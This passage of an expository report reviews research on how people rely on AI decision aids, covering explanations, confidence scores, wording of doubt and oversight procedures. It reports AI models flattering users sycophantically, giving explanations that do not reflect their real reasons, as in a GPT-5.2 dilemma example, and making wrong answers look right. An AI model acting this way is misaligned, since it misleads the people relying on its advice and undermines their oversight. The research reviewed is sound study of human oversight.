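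In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from responses that the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity. The responses included an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources also made them more likely to accept right answers, though by a smaller amount, and less likely to accept wrong ones.

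However, sources help only people who look at them, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked on links. A participant in the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (2026) explained why they looked at the evidence: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Sources may therefore do little to help a reviewer who isn't already suspicious.

Reoffending is the hardest case. Suppose 60 of every 100 defendants with identical records are re-arrested. The most accurate prediction for each is re-arrest, which will be wrong for 40. Because the records are identical, no explanation based on them can show a judge which 40. Fok and Weld list 29 results, four of which come from reoffending or pretrial detention. Explanations did not help people using an aid outperform both unaided people and the aid alone in any of those four.

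Appropriate reliance is usually defined as accepting advice only when it is right. Fok and Weld illustrate a weakness in this definition with two identical loan applications that receive the same advice, after which one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the definition, a loan officer should have treated the two applications differently. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the officer relied on whichever was more likely to be right at the time, her own judgment or the aid.

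An explanation can still reveal some mistakes in such cases. A judge might notice that the record includes another person's arrest, and a doctor might notice that an AI system diagnosed lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. The advice could still be right despite the mistake, so the judge or doctor would have to decide the case without it.

### Written reasons from language models

A language model can supply fluent reasons for any recommendation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw reasons the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

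The reasons made people more likely to follow the prediction, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make them significantly more accurate. Bansal's team found a similar result for highlighted words, although here the comparison group saw the prediction without a confidence score. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive reasons may also have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong.

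Being able to ask questions may not help either. Samu and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment on loan decisions by He and colleagues, in which people could talk with a decision aid about its advice. Conversation increased people's trust and over-reliance but reduced their understanding of which features of an application mattered.

People may also judge an explanation by whether they agree with the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) put errors into step-by-step reasoning by language models. Participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the answer, even when the reasoning was flawed, and those who agreed more also noticed fewer errors. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, though, people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so a reader who looked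 only for contradictions would have missed most of the errors.

Written explanations may also fail to reflect how the model reached its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a convincing explanation can hide this mismatch, and cites research on "adversarial helpfulness", where an explanation makes a wrong answer look right.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations help, on average, to predict how it will behave in other cases. But about 7% of explanations from the most advanced models tested were so misleading that every system using them to predict the model's behaviour predicted incorrectly. For two small models, the figure was about 15%.

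In one example, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which four men would die if it did nothing and four women would die if it acted. It chose to do nothing, explaining that it would not act when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to act, so the men died again. The principle it gave could not have been its whole reason, but nobody could have known this from the first answer alone.

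A recruiter who reads "limited leadership experience" beside a candidate's name cannot tell whether the model would have written the same thing about an identical CV with a different name. An auditor can test this by submitting both CVs to the model.

Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful matters less than whether it lets the person verify the answer. This is persuasive for a legal citation, which is useful if it proves correct, however the model found it. It is less persuasive for hiring and lending, where a reviewer often can't verify the answer and the model may have based it on grounds the law forbids.

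### What a duty to explain can do for a reviewer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. If a similarly general law required decision aids to explain their advice to reviewers, a bank could probably comply by using any of the four loan explanations. Its officers might then accept more of both the right and the wrong advice.

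A duty to give more specific explanations could help officers catch factual errors. An officer cannot check "Missed payments −14", but if the explanation gives the dates of the two payments and links to the bank statement, she can see within seconds whether the aid has its facts right. She would still need a reason to look, and enough time to decide the case herself if the facts are wrong.

Explanations can also reveal that an aid relies on something it should not, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. But an officer who sees one application at a time would find this hard to notice. Auditors can study the whole model, as the researchers did with the apartment formula, or change one detail of an application and see whether the advice changes.

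If the file is correct and the outcome depends on things that nobody can know yet, an explanation gives the officer no way to tell whether the advice is right, and may just make her more confident in it. The applicant may find the same explanation more useful, because she knows whether she missed the payments it mentions.

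## Confidence scores and the way a system words its advice

Even if an aid can't give a loan officer a reason she can check, it may be able to show her how likely its advice is to be wrong. Many aids can produce a confidence score, which estimates the chance that a particular recommendation is right. For example, if an aid puts a defendant's risk of re-arrest at 30%, it predicts "no re-arrest" with 70% confidence.

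A reviewer could use confidence scores to decide where to spend her time, accepting high-confidence advice and working through the low-confidence cases herself. This improves her decisions only if the scores predict the system's errors well and she does better than the system on the low-confidence cases.

### When a confidence score is calibrated

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the aid is right. For example, the aid should be right in 80% of the cases with a score of 80%. The table shows two hypothetical aids that give the same scores to 300 cases.

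| Confidence score | Cases | Calibrated aid right | Overconfident aid right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 65 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 75 |

Researchers often measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They group cases into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps:

expected calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of cases in the band × gap between confidence and accuracy)

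The calibrated aid has an error of zero. For the overconfident aid, the error is ⅓ × 10 + ⅓ × 15 + ⅓ × 20 = 15 percentage points.

Even perfectly calibrated scores may not help a reviewer choose which cases to check. For example, an aid could be right in 80% of cases and give every case a score of 80%. The overconfident aid's scores would help her, even though they are too high, because it is right more often when its score is 95% than when it is 60%. A common measure of how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one.

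Confidence scores, like a person's trust, can be calibrated on average but wrong for particular groups. If the screening tool described earlier gave everyone a score of 80%, that would be too low for sales applicants and too high for engineers. To test the scores on the tool's red ratings, an employer would have to try out some of the candidates it would otherwise have rejected.

### Better-placed trust without better decisions

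*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether calibrated scores improve people's decisions. Seventy-two online workers predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and years of education. After 20 practice cases, each worker made 40 predictions, with a small bonus for right answers and a smaller penalty for wrong ones. In each case, they gave their own answer first, then chose between it and the model's.

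Half the workers saw the model's confidence, worded as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated, and they drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%.

As intended, workers who saw the scores chose the model's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while workers who did not see them chose it about equally often at every confidence level. The scores had this effect even when workers could not see the model's prediction before deciding whether to hand the case over.

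But the workers' final answers were no more accurate. On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every confidence level. The cases where the model had low confidence were also hard for the workers, so replacing its answer with their own did not help. When the model had high confidence, the workers had usually given the same answer already, so its advice could correct few mistakes.

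Suppose an aid gives 100 applications a confidence score of 90% and another 100 a score of 60%, and both scores are calibrated. A recruiter who always follows the aid gets 90 + 60 = 150 right. If she decides the 60% group herself and gets 55 right, her total falls to 145. If she knows the field well and gets 75 right, it rises to 165. Deciding these cases herself improves her total only if she gets more than 60 of them right.

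Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers this kind of advantage by leaving marital status, the most important fact, out of the model and telling them so. This did not significantly change how they used the model. However, the model was 83% accurate on ordinary test cases without marital status and 84% accurate with it, so the extra fact added little. With only nine workers in each combination of conditions, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest improvement.

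### How people read a score

Two people can interpret the same confidence score differently, and so can researchers. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that one study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium. People may also give a score little weight. In an experiment described in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), confidence scores barely affected trust.

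Vodrahalli and colleagues found in 2022 that making a system look more confident than it was could improve people's accuracy. This may be because people can underuse an algorithm's advice even when they prefer it to a person's, as Logg and colleagues found. But an exaggerated score also makes wrong advice more persuasive, and a reviewer who discovered the exaggeration would have good reason to distrust every later score.

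Fregosi and colleagues studied what happens when a system's stated confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered, saw the advice of a simulated aid and could then change their answers. The aid was right on ten puzzles, and a label described its confidence as high, medium or low. The label matched the advice on eight puzzles, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was the reverse on seven and medium on the other five.

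Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label suited the advice and by 2 when it did not. When the aid was wrong, people were more likely to abandon a right answer if its confidence was high. The researchers' index of automation bias, which compares the odds of giving up a right answer with the odds of keeping it, was 0.46 with high confidence and 0.14 with low confidence. When the aid was right, people were more likely to reject its advice if its confidence was low. A similar index for these rejections was about 6 with low confidence and 0.5 with high confidence.

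The difference between 20 points and 2 overstates what calibration can do. An aid with calibrated scores is still wrong in one of every five cases it scores at 80%, but Fregosi and colleagues counted every confident wrong answer as miscalibrated. In effect, they compared confidence labels that were always right with labels that were always wrong, and no real aid can offer labels that are always right. All participants also saw the same advice on the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may have come from the puzzles themselves. The experiment is better evidence that people follow confidence whether or not it is justified.

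### What people infer from a language model's wording

A language model usually gives advice without a confidence score, so people judge its confidence from its wording. The model also assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these can indicate fairly well whether it is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information reaches the reader.

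The study used GPT-3.5's and PaLM 2's answers to multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o's answers to short trivia questions. Participants saw each answer with the model's explanation, but not its probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Across two experiments, 301 people each judged answers to 40 questions.

People generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities had an AUC of 0.75 for both sets of multiple-choice questions and 0.78 for the trivia. The text participants read left out most of the information in those probabilities, and their estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 or 0.60, only slightly better than guessing.

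In the second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how much doubt they expressed. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People trusted the long explanations more, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong with them than with only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's probabilities. From the second experiment they kept only the judgements in which it had happened to do so: "I am not sure" when the probability was low, "I am somewhat sure" when it was in the middle and "I am sure" when it was high. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy and they separated right answers from wrong ones better. (No participant used a model whose wording was consistently honest, so the experiment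 doesn't show how people would learn to respond to one.)

But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most lacked the knowledge to answer without the model. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in the income experiment, they had better information about when to doubt the advice but no better answer of their own.

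Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In a trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" but 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", although many writers would use the two phrases interchangeably. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that few people rated each phrase. The gap between the two similar phrases may therefore be partly chance, but the gap between 4% and 96% is far too large to explain that way.

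### Doubt in the first person

A model that expresses uncertainty may prompt people to look for the answer elsewhere when they can. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked, including their own internet searches. One group worked without an AI system, while the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. Some of the same researchers ran the 2025 experiment on explanations and sources.

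For one of these groups, a random half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, a random half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
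| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

(People without the AI could not agree with it knowingly. Their 58.4% is how often they reached the same answer by themselves.)

First-person doubt significantly reduced agreement with the system and raised accuracy. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. The participants' comments suggest a reason. Those who saw first-person doubt more often attributed it to the system's own limits (20.7% against 7.4%), while those who saw impersonal doubt more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. A reviewer who thinks the question is hard for everyone has less reason to think she could answer it better than the system.

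The doubt helped even though it was random, but this result depended on the system being right only half the time. Within the first-person group, a doubtful opening lowered participants' accuracy by 3 percentage points (from 92.2% to 89.2%) on questions the system got right, and raised it by 8.4 points (from 43.6% to 52.0%) on those it got wrong. On these figures, random doubt would do more harm than good if the system were right more than about 74% of the time, since 0.74 × 3 is roughly 0.26 × 8.4. These estimates are imprecise and come from an exploratory analysis, but it still holds that the more accurate an aid is, the more its expressions of doubt have to coincide with its errors to be useful.

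### Agreement, warmth and fluency

A colleague who hesitates may be unsure, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right. A reviewer can therefore learn little about the quality of its advice from how fluent it sounds. A friendly tone or a readiness to agree can also increase a reviewer's trust in a model without making the model more accurate.

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them when it should not. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models, when asked for personal advice, endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In two experiments with 1,604 people in total, participants either imagined themselves in a conflict or discussed one of their own with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies became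 more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more, rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again.

In the imagined conflicts, the researchers also varied whether the replies sounded human or machine-like. The effect on people's judgement appeared with both styles, which suggests that agreement mattered more than sounding human.

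More flattery does not always increase trust. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini under four conditions. They told it to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic, and in the fourth condition they gave it no special instructions. On a test in which a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, the model was right 81.9% of the time with the accuracy instructions, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% with the strongly sycophantic ones.

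About 400 people then used one of the four versions, half to discuss policy questions and half to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary version, perhaps because it already agreed with users so often. On one set of questions, the ordinary version sided with the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time.

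The ratings don't show that people dislike accuracy itself, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on separate tests, and a person discussing a four-day working week could not see the results. People may have reacted to the accurate version's manner, since its instructions told it to be respectful but also to point out problems in the user's reasoning. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions, and their final emails were of similar quality. Still, an organisation that had relied on users' ratings would have rejected the version that was least likely to change a right answer under pressure.

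A sycophantic aid is dangerous for a reviewer because its agreement looks like a second opinion. Suppose a caseworker is right in 70% of yes-or-no cases, and an aid whose errors are unrelated to hers is right in 80%. When the two agree, the chance that they are right is (0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 90%. Now suppose she tells a chatbot her view before asking for its answer, and it agrees with her 90% of the time whether she is right or wrong. Its agreement leaves her chance of being right at 70%, but she may well feel as sure as if it were 90%. She would do better to ask without revealing what she thinks.

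### How to word advice for a decision

A model should express more doubt in cases where it is more likely to be wrong. Telling it to sound more modest would not achieve this, because it could then express as much doubt about right answers as wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues prompted the models twice, first for an answer and its probability, then for an explanation with a matching degree of doubt. A supplier could do something similar, but would have to check the probabilities against real cases of the kind its customers handle.

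A statement of doubt should also give the reviewer something to check. For example, a model helping a caseworker assess a housing application could write, "I'm not sure she meets the residence rule, because the file has two different moving dates. The tenancy agreement should settle it." This message is short, in the first person, and about one fact the caseworker can look up. A general warning that AI can make mistakes would also be true, but it wouldn't show the caseworker where to look.

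One objection is that people stop noticing warnings they see all the time. Putting the same warning on every answer also can't help a reviewer choose which ones to check. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. If all 1,000 carry the same warning, she has to check an average of 20 answers to find each mistake. If only 100 answers are worded as uncertain, and 35 of those are wrong, she will find a mistake in about one of every three uncertain answers she checks.

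The model would express no doubt about the other 15 mistakes, and she might trust those answers more because it had expressed doubt about others. The medical experiment showed little sign of this. When the system was wrong but expressed no doubt, people were right 43.6% of the time if it had worded its doubts on other questions in the first person, 32.8% if it had worded them impersonally, and 33.0% if it never expressed any. But they answered only eight questions, and a caseworker who had used a model for months might react differently.

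The same limit applies to the objection. In these short experiments, people took the system's doubt seriously, and in the logic puzzles they took it too seriously, rejecting correct answers that the system gave with low confidence. It is unclear whether they would still notice the doubt after thousands of cases. Some may also come to see it as a way to avoid liability, as a few participants in the medical experiment already did. One thought the system hedged "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong".

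People can also believe a warning and still not act on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its effect on them. A warning that a chatbot tends to agree with people doesn't identify which advice is wrong or give the user another view of the conflict they asked about.

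Suppliers have a commercial reason to leave doubt out of a system's advice. In the medical experiment, people who saw the system express doubt in the first person were less inclined to use it (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without doubt), although they answered more questions correctly. In the logic puzzles, people rated the aid's advice as more useful when its confidence was high (2.48 out of 4, against 1.87 when it was low). Whether that confidence was justified affected their ratings much less. A supplier that adjusts the wording to please reviewers may remove the phrases that prompt them to check the advice.

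## Procedures and working conditions that change how people use advice

An employer may have no say in how a supplier words the aid's advice, but it decides when staff see the advice, who else reads the file and how long staff have for each file. These choices can help even if the aid gives no sign of when it is wrong. Most of them take up some of the working time that the aid was meant to save.

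### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a person's quick judgement with a step that makes her think the case through. Medicine used such steps before AI, including checklists and the diagnostic time-out, in which a doctor pauses to reconsider.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing steps on 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, the workers had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated aid suggested replacements and explained them with figures for carbohydrate and flavour. In a quarter of the meals, it failed to identify the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained little.

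Some workers saw the advice at once. Others answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button if they wanted to see it. The table shows how accurately each group identified the main source of carbohydrate.

| | No aid | Advice at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the aid was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
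| Followed the aid when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing steps reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points and did not differ significantly in their effect. But people with a forcing step still did much worse on these meals than people with no aid.

Forcing also left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy rose 19 points on the quarter of meals where the aid was wrong, which should have added nearly 5 points to the total, but the total rose by only 1. This implies that accuracy fell by about 5 points, from roughly 72% to 67%, on the meals where the aid was right. Forcing therefore suits decisions in which accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice. For example, a recruiter might want it for red ratings but not for green ones.

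Workers rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also reported slightly less trust in these designs and slightly less interest in using them, though both differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people tended to handle wrong advice best when they trusted and liked the system least.

Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the workers at the median. Forcing cut over-reliance from 77% to 57% in the upper half and from 50% to 37% in the lower half, though the lower half's drop could be due to chance. When the aid was wrong, forcing raised how often workers chose the best replacement from 2% to 11% in the upper half, but only from 3% to 6% in the lower half. However, both halves improved by similar amounts at finding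 the carbohydrate, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The researchers tested each half separately, which is weaker evidence of unequal benefit than directly testing whether the effect of forcing differed between the halves.

In a later study of 373 participants, described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition. One possible reason is that a closer look at a patient's file may not settle whether the patient will become violent, whereas a worker who looks again at a picture of a meal can see what the aid missed.

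Asking people for an answer first doesn't always make them more independent. The veterinary radiologists who had to commit to a diagnosis accepted fewer of the aid's flags, but *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that, among 11 physicians, those who formed their own hypotheses before using an AI agent agreed with it more than those who worked alongside it throughout, and were no more accurate. However, all five physicians in the first group were specialists, while three of the six in the second were still in training, so the order of work may not explain the difference.

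The three steps take very different amounts of time. For 200 applications, a 30-second wait adds an hour and 40 minutes. Deciding first requires reading every application properly, which took almost 17 hours in the earlier example. A button adds almost no time, but a busy recruiter may press it for every application. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also warns that too much disruption can add to mental load and make people perform worse. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

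### Help that depends on how much the reviewer trusts the aid

One way to choose those cases is to ask the reviewer how much she trusts the aid. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had lay people answer science questions and doctors diagnose patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave an initial answer, saw a simulated aid's answer and confidence, and then made a final decision. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 10.

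Doctors' trust in the aid after one problem predicted their reliance on it in the next. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then made the aid respond to these ratings. If trust was below 5, it gave a few sentences in support of its answer. If trust was above 8, it gave a counter-explanation, meaning one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. They judged the results by the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, counting only problems on which the person had first disagreed with the aid.

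When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced this sum by 9–38% across the three versions of the experiment and raised accuracy by 10–19%. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced it by 19–36% and raised accuracy by 8–20%. When the researchers used both in one session, each worked about as well as it had alone.

A further test with 60 people used Llama 3.1, a real language model, instead of the simulated aid. The table covers the disagreements that arose when trust was low or high.

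| | Ordinary advice | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of both, low and high trust together | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Accuracy, low and high trust together | 58.4% | 67.8% |

People switched to right advice more often than to wrong advice, and the difference (100% minus the sum) rose from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. If people had only become more or less willing to switch, both rates would have moved in the same direction, so they seem to have become better at telling when to switch.

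Explanations helped less when they appeared on every problem, and supporting explanations shown every time made the doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people lost faith in the supporting explanations after seeing many misleading ones, and read the counter-explanations less closely when they were always there. If so, their attention to the counter-explanations declined within thirty problems.

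Pauses gave mixed results. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, a ten-second message before the advice, saying that the AI was thinking, did not help. The aid did no extra thinking in that time, so a reviewer who found out would have a new reason for distrust.

This method is hard to use in an office. It requires people to rate their trust after every case, and participants based their ratings on correct answers that recruiters never see. The researchers tried to estimate trust from the record of each session instead, but even their best estimates correlated only about 0.5 with the trust people reported.

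High trust may also be deserved. If an aid is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who rates her trust in it at 9 has judged it well, and giving her reasons to doubt it will mostly turn her against correct advice. A fixed trust threshold doesn't account for the aid's accuracy, so Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that later systems compare a person's trust with how good the aid is. They also want systems to tell people when their trust is being tracked. Otherwise a supplier could use the same technique to win over sceptical reviewers whose doubts were justified.

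### Training and accountability

Showing reviewers examples of an aid's failures takes less work than changing how they make every decision. The clinicians in the Beijing knee study had this kind of briefing, and they still gave up about a quarter of their right answers when the aid was wrong. The briefing may have helped a little, since the study had no group without it to compare against. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which forcing steps at the moment of decision worked better than teaching doctors about their biases in advance.

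Examples of the system's failures should help most if the failures share a feature the reviewer can see, as in the supplier's warning about two-column CVs. Otherwise she can only become more cautious about every candidate, which will make her reject correct advice too.

Employers can also hold people accountable, either for the outcome of a decision or for how they reached it. Rewards for right answers reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments. But in hiring, bad hires are the only mistakes employers discover, so a recruiter judged by outcomes is safest if she rejects anyone the tool marks red.

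Accountability for the process avoids this problem, because a manager can ask the recruiter the same day what she read and why she rejected someone. But it is easier to fake, because the recruiter can glance at the colour and then write a plausible reason, or have a language model write one. To check whether the reason came from the file, the manager could give the file, without the rating, to somebody else.

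### A second reader who has not seen the advice

To reduce errors, a second person has to work independently of the first. In Skitka's study, pairs of students who shared one automated aid made about as many errors as students working alone.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI system each assess a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In simulations using ten existing datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake news, this procedure was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

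The procedure was about 10 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, which matters for anyone who wants people to catch an AI's mistakes. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

When people disagreed with the advice they received, they adopted it in 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Second readers, who had no advice, agreed with the AI in 71% of such cases when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. The gap was 14 points for the first group and 18 for the second, so second readers were only slightly better at picking the cases in which the AI was right. The main difference was that they agreed with it more often, which improves accuracy when the AI is usually right. People and the AI also tended to find the same cases hard, so a second human opinion often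 repeated the AI's mistake.

The results depended heavily on the second reader's skill. Compared with ordinary advice, a weak first reader gained 17 points when a strong second reader broke the ties, but lost about 1 point when the second reader was also weak. The procedure also did worse than explained advice in three of 16 comparisons, all on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone did barely better than chance.

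Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had already given in other experiments, so their study does not show how a second reader behaves when she knows that a file has reached her because of a dispute. The procedure also takes a lot of work, because second readers had to decide 22% to 49% of cases. With 200 applications, one recruiter would read all 200 without help and another would reread 44 to 98 of them, so a screening tool would not save the employer any time.

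### Caseload, targets and penalties

Suppose a recruiter has one seven-hour day to review 200 applications, which gives her about two minutes for each. If a proper reading takes five minutes, she has time to read only 84 properly, and the rest would take nearly ten more hours. Making her enter her own decision before she sees the system's advice doesn't give her that time. She will probably guess from the first lines of each CV, and her guesses will be recorded as 200 independent judgements.

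A target for how often reviewers disagree with the aid can also do harm by making good reviewers less accurate. In the hypothetical test of 100 cases, reviewers C and D each overrode the aid nine times. C was right in seven of those overrides and D in three. If their manager allows only five overrides and each reviewer drops four at random, C's expected score falls from 85 to about 83 and D's rises from 77 to about 78. Both scores move closer to the 80 that the aid would have scored alone.

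Extra work can act as an informal penalty for disagreeing. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written case and a signature, a reviewer with a full queue has a reason to agree whatever she thinks of the advice. This doesn't always stop people from disagreeing, since Allegheny's screeners resisted wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval. An employer could weaken the incentive to agree by also asking for reasons for a random share of agreements, so that reviewers couldn't be sure of avoiding an explanation by agreeing.

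### What people say about overseeing an AI

Two studies of oversight as a job asked what the work is like and what makes people want to do it well.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops with 12 people who had experience of marking student work, half from computer science and half from psychology. They had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Afterwards they discussed what they had needed and built paper models of a better interface.

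Most of the people checking the AI's marks began by marking every answer again and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found that this was impossible in the time available and saved no work. Several felt bored or useless. Some then switched to checking answers that looked unusual or students just below the pass mark, and some to checking whatever was easiest.

Participants' feelings also influenced which errors they looked for. One searched for marks the AI had given too generously, and felt bad about taking them away. Another looked for students the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the work more. Reviewers may therefore search harder for errors in one direction, and the direction could depend on how their employer describes the job. For example, a recruiter whose manager asks her to catch weak candidates among those marked green has little reason to open the applications marked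 red.

In their paper prototypes, participants sorted answers by the AI's confidence, and two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark because it drew them back into marking everything. Leaving it out makes sense if the aim is to find patterns in the AI's errors, but it is less helpful to a student whose answer nobody reads.

Faas and colleagues combined these findings with SMART, a model from work psychology in which good work is stimulating, gives people mastery and autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. This gave them twelve points for designers to consider, such as whether reviewers understand their role and can see what their corrections achieve. They recorded what workshop participants thought and felt, but did not measure how many of the AI's errors the participants caught. None of the participants had used AI for marking before.

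*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors at work on a university statistics course. The tutors reviewed anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and each had to give written feedback on at least five a week. The researchers used action research, in which they study a workplace, change something and study the effect. They sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

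The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. In week 9 the researchers added ways for tutors to filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues, message students and read comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' past feedback to revise the assistant's instructions.

Tutors most liked the filter, which let them choose what to read, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. After the changes, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery. But they had used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the study had no comparison group and did not measure whether they noticed more of the assistant's mistakes. Because there were only eight tutors, the questionnaires can support what came up in discussion but are not strong evidence on their own.

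The failures are more informative because better screens did not fix them. Tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered, and with reason, since the course had used it to change the assistant only once. Five conversations a week was manageable, yet one tutor called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Giving reviewers fewer cases may therefore not be enough if nothing happens when they find a mistake.

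The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. They gave contradictory feedback, noticed this and asked for guidance. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show reviewers where they disagree, but that someone with authority over the system has to decide what the system should do. A hiring team has the same problem if it has never settled what makes a candidate suitable. If two recruiters read the same application carefully and one overrode the tool while the other agreed with it, their manager would have no basis for saying which was mistaken.

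## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

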